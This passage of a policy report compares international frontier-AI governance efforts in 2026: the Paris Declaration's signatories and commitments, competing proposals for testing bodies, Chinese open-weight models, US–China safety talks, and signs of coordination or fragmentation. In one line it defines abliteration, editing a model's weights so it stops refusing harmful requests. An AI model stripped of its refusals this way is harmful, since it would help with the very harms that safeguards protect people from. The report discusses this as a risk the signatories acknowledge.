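France's declaration followed on 9 November, seven weeks after the Call. Press reports disagree about who signed it. BetaKit counted six governments and ten companies, while the text that the Government of the Netherlands published lists nine of each:

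- *Governments:* Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- *Companies:* Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Macron later told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX. The declaration was still open to new signatories, so his figures may include governments and companies that joined after 9 November.

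The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to accept responsibility according to their role, which for governments includes clarifying who is liable when large-scale damage crosses borders, and to share information and early warnings about serious incidents.

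Some details go further than earlier texts. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results and methods. Agreeing on a format would settle one of the questions the Network left open. Developers promised that they would be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, which many release rules don't cover. They also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a technique that changes a model's weights so it stops refusing harmful requests. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

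The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that has never let an outsider test its models before launch could argue that it is keeping the promise.

Of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris in November, and they did so although their own government did not. If the White House again asks them to withhold a model from AISI, they will have to choose between that request and the spirit of what they signed in Paris. They would probably side with Washington, because it can impose export controls on them and the other signatories have set no penalty.

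Nobody has yet said who will run the repository or when it will open. On 12 November, the UK and Norway agreed to share testing practice and promote "more complementary and interoperable" AI governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal obligations, but it brings Norway, which isn't one of the Network's ten members, slightly closer to the Network's methods.

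### Who would run the proposed bodies

Several politicians and company heads want a new organisation to test frontier models or set standards for them. The proposals differ most in who would be in charge.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Power over a release | Role for other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's technology stability board | Governments, starting with the G7 | Evaluation before release, with no stated power to block | Depends on who joins |
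| Hassabis's standards body | A mostly independent board, backed by Washington and funded by developers | Voluntary review at first, later a condition for entering the US market | None |
| Altman's international forum | Governments, led by the United States | Unclear | Membership under American leadership |
| Amodei's federal agency | The US government | Legal power to block unsafe models | None |
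| The UN institution in the Call | UN member states | Standards and verification, with no stated power to block | Open in principle to every UN member |

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the *technology stability board* with his G7 counterparts in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He said it would evaluate models before release. Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board coordinates national regulators and makes recommendations but doesn't inspect banks or have legal power over them. A board that tested models itself would have a quite different role, and it would need access that the US government can restrict.

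Demis Hassabis published a plan in July for a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, all frontier models would have to pass them to enter the US market, including foreign and open-weight models. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral.

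Allies would gain a published testing protocol, which the current American review does not offer. But the US government would keep the export controls it used in June, and a French company such as Mistral might have to pass an American test that no European had helped design. TechCentral observed that African governments would have no say in a body that decided which models reached their markets. Wheeler warned that a process confined to the companies would solve the companies' problems and let governments appear to be doing something.

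In the Financial Times, Sam Altman called for *a US-led forum*. Foreign governments might get seats in it, unlike under Hassabis's plan. At the UN Security Council in September, Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and rapid incident-reporting systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

The *federal agency* that Dario Amodei proposed in June would resemble the American aviation regulator and would have the legal power to block an unsafe model. It is the strictest of the proposals and leaves the decision entirely to one country. An ally that trusted the agency would get much safer models without doing any work. If the agency lowered its standards under a later president, the ally would have no vote and no test results of its own. At the Security Council, Amodei also proposed narrow international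 agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

All three company heads would give the leading role to the United States, where their companies do most of their business. An allied government could still ask for its testing institute to have a seat on Hassabis's proposed board, or at least to receive the full test results. That seems easier to obtain than a new international organisation, because the board would need people who can run the tests.

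### Acting sooner, and leaving countries out

A small group can move faster than the UN. France gathered its signatures within seven weeks of the Call, while Guterres is still asking states to begin talks. The group can also try a method first, so others can see whether it works. If the Paris repository opens with results from three or four institutes, a country with no institute could use them immediately.

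The Paris signatories moved quickly partly because they avoided difficult questions, such as which test result should delay a launch. A group that settled those questions would take longer, but it could probably still reach agreement sooner than 193 countries could.

The group may also ignore harm to countries outside it. In the earlier game between two allies, with c = 5 and h = s = 2, each ally lost 5 if both had strict rules and 4 if both had lax ones, so they preferred lax rules. Suppose each lax rule also does harm of 3 to the rest of the world. The total loss is then 14 under two lax rules (8 for the allies and 6 for the other countries) and 10 under two strict ones. Strict rules would be better for the world as a whole, but each ally would lose 1 more than under lax rules and would refuse unless the other countries had a vote or something to offer.

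Outsiders may also lose out if allies give powerful cyber models only to trusted partners. A power company in Ghana may run the same software as one in Canada, but the Canadian company could fix flaws in it months earlier. Public patches would help both companies if the partners report the flaws to the software's maintainers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI needs to spread faster in the global South. If allies want countries there to accept strict release rules, they will have to show that the rules aren't a way of keeping the best models for themselves.

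China is offering an alternative to the allied rules through its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Countries that had no part in writing the allied rules have more reason to consider joining it. The two groups needn't conflict if countries can belong to both and use the same tests, but rival standards would force smaller countries to choose one or do the paperwork twice.

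There are already signs of a split. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but no Chinese company was on the Paris list in November 2026.

### Chinese models with published weights

An allied rule also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes its model weights. According to TechCentral, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and has released his latest model openly.

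How much this matters depends on how far behind the Chinese models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The weights of nearly all the leading Chinese models were public, so at the average gap, a skill that first appears in an American model on 1 January would be available to download around 1 August.

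The estimate is almost a year old and combines many benchmarks, so the gap in hacking could be larger or smaller. Anthropic found that the freely available Kimi K2.7 could do the tasks that led to the June directive, which suggests the gap can be close to zero for particular tasks. An official planning how quickly hospitals must repair their software should therefore assume four months or less rather than seven.

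An allied review can still give defenders time to prepare. If Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American models, delaying an American release also delays Chinese releases. Once a Chinese model is public, allies can at least test it without anyone's permission and warn the companies whose software it can attack.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States rejects global rules but is willing to discuss some of the same problems with China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was not working, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials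 (VOA, 2026).

Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would use the talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. The main result he announced afterwards was instead an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

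The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

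Most allies are not part of these talks. If the warning mechanism starts working, Beijing could hear about an accident at an American laboratory before Ottawa does. Allies would still benefit from a warning that prevented a crisis between two nuclear powers, and they can reasonably ask Washington for the same notice. Shared test methods would help them more, because a Chinese developer is much more likely to accept a test that its own government helped choose. However, the two governments might choose methods that differ from the Network's, and its other members would then have to adapt or maintain two systems.

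### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States does join allied agreements when they protect its technology. On 15 November, days before the Shenzhen summit, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration covers the supply chains behind AI, including chips, minerals, ports and energy. Its signatories promise to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative that began in December 2025, according to VOA. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

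The declaration sets no conditions on releasing a model, but it shows which partners the US government chooses. The table shows which of the main like-minded governments were among the first signatories of each of the three texts.

| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | Signed |
| United Kingdom | – | Signed | Signed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | – |
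| France | – | Signed | – |
| Germany | Signed | – | – |
| Italy | – | – | – |
| Japan | – | Signed | Signed |
| Australia | Signed | – | Signed |
| New Zealand | – | – | – |
| South Korea | – | – | Signed |
| Singapore | Signed | – | Signed |
| European Commission | Signed | – | – |

India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed in San Francisco. No country was on the first list for all three texts. The texts don't necessarily conflict, since a government can want both secure chips and tested models. But if Washington revives the idea of trusted partners for restricted models, it could easily start with the San Francisco list, which would leave out Canada, France and Germany.

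### Signs of widening or splitting

The number of signatures is the easiest indicator to measure but the least informative, because signing these texts requires almost nothing of a government. Officials can learn more from changes in what governments and developers do.

| What to check | Sign of widening | Sign of splitting | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Newcomers help revise the text | Founders write it and others may only sign | Kenya and South Africa signed the Call; Sierra Leone signed in Paris |
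| Membership of several groups | Countries join both allied and Chinese-led bodies | One group penalises members of the other | No penalties announced |
| Incident definitions | Brussels, Washington and Beijing use the same core list | Each group keeps its own | The Paris signatories promise to align theirs; the US–China mechanism was not working in mid-November |
| Test results | Any government can read the findings and ask questions | Only members see them | The Paris repository is a promise |
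| Developers | American and Chinese companies accept the same tests | Each answers only to its own government | No Chinese company was on the first Paris list |
| Access to models | Countries outside the group get models and patches at about the same time | They get them months later or not at all | American partners came first for the latest Mythos models |

Incident reporting is probably the first place to look for signs that governments can coordinate. Altman, Bengio, the Paris signatories and the leaders who signed the Call all asked for shared reports, and the United States and China are discussing their own version. If governments that want the same thing can't agree on a short list of events to report, they are unlikely to agree on which models to hold back.

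A useful check in November 2027 would be to ask officials in Sierra Leone, which signed in Paris and builds no frontier models, whether they have received a warning or a test result they could act on.
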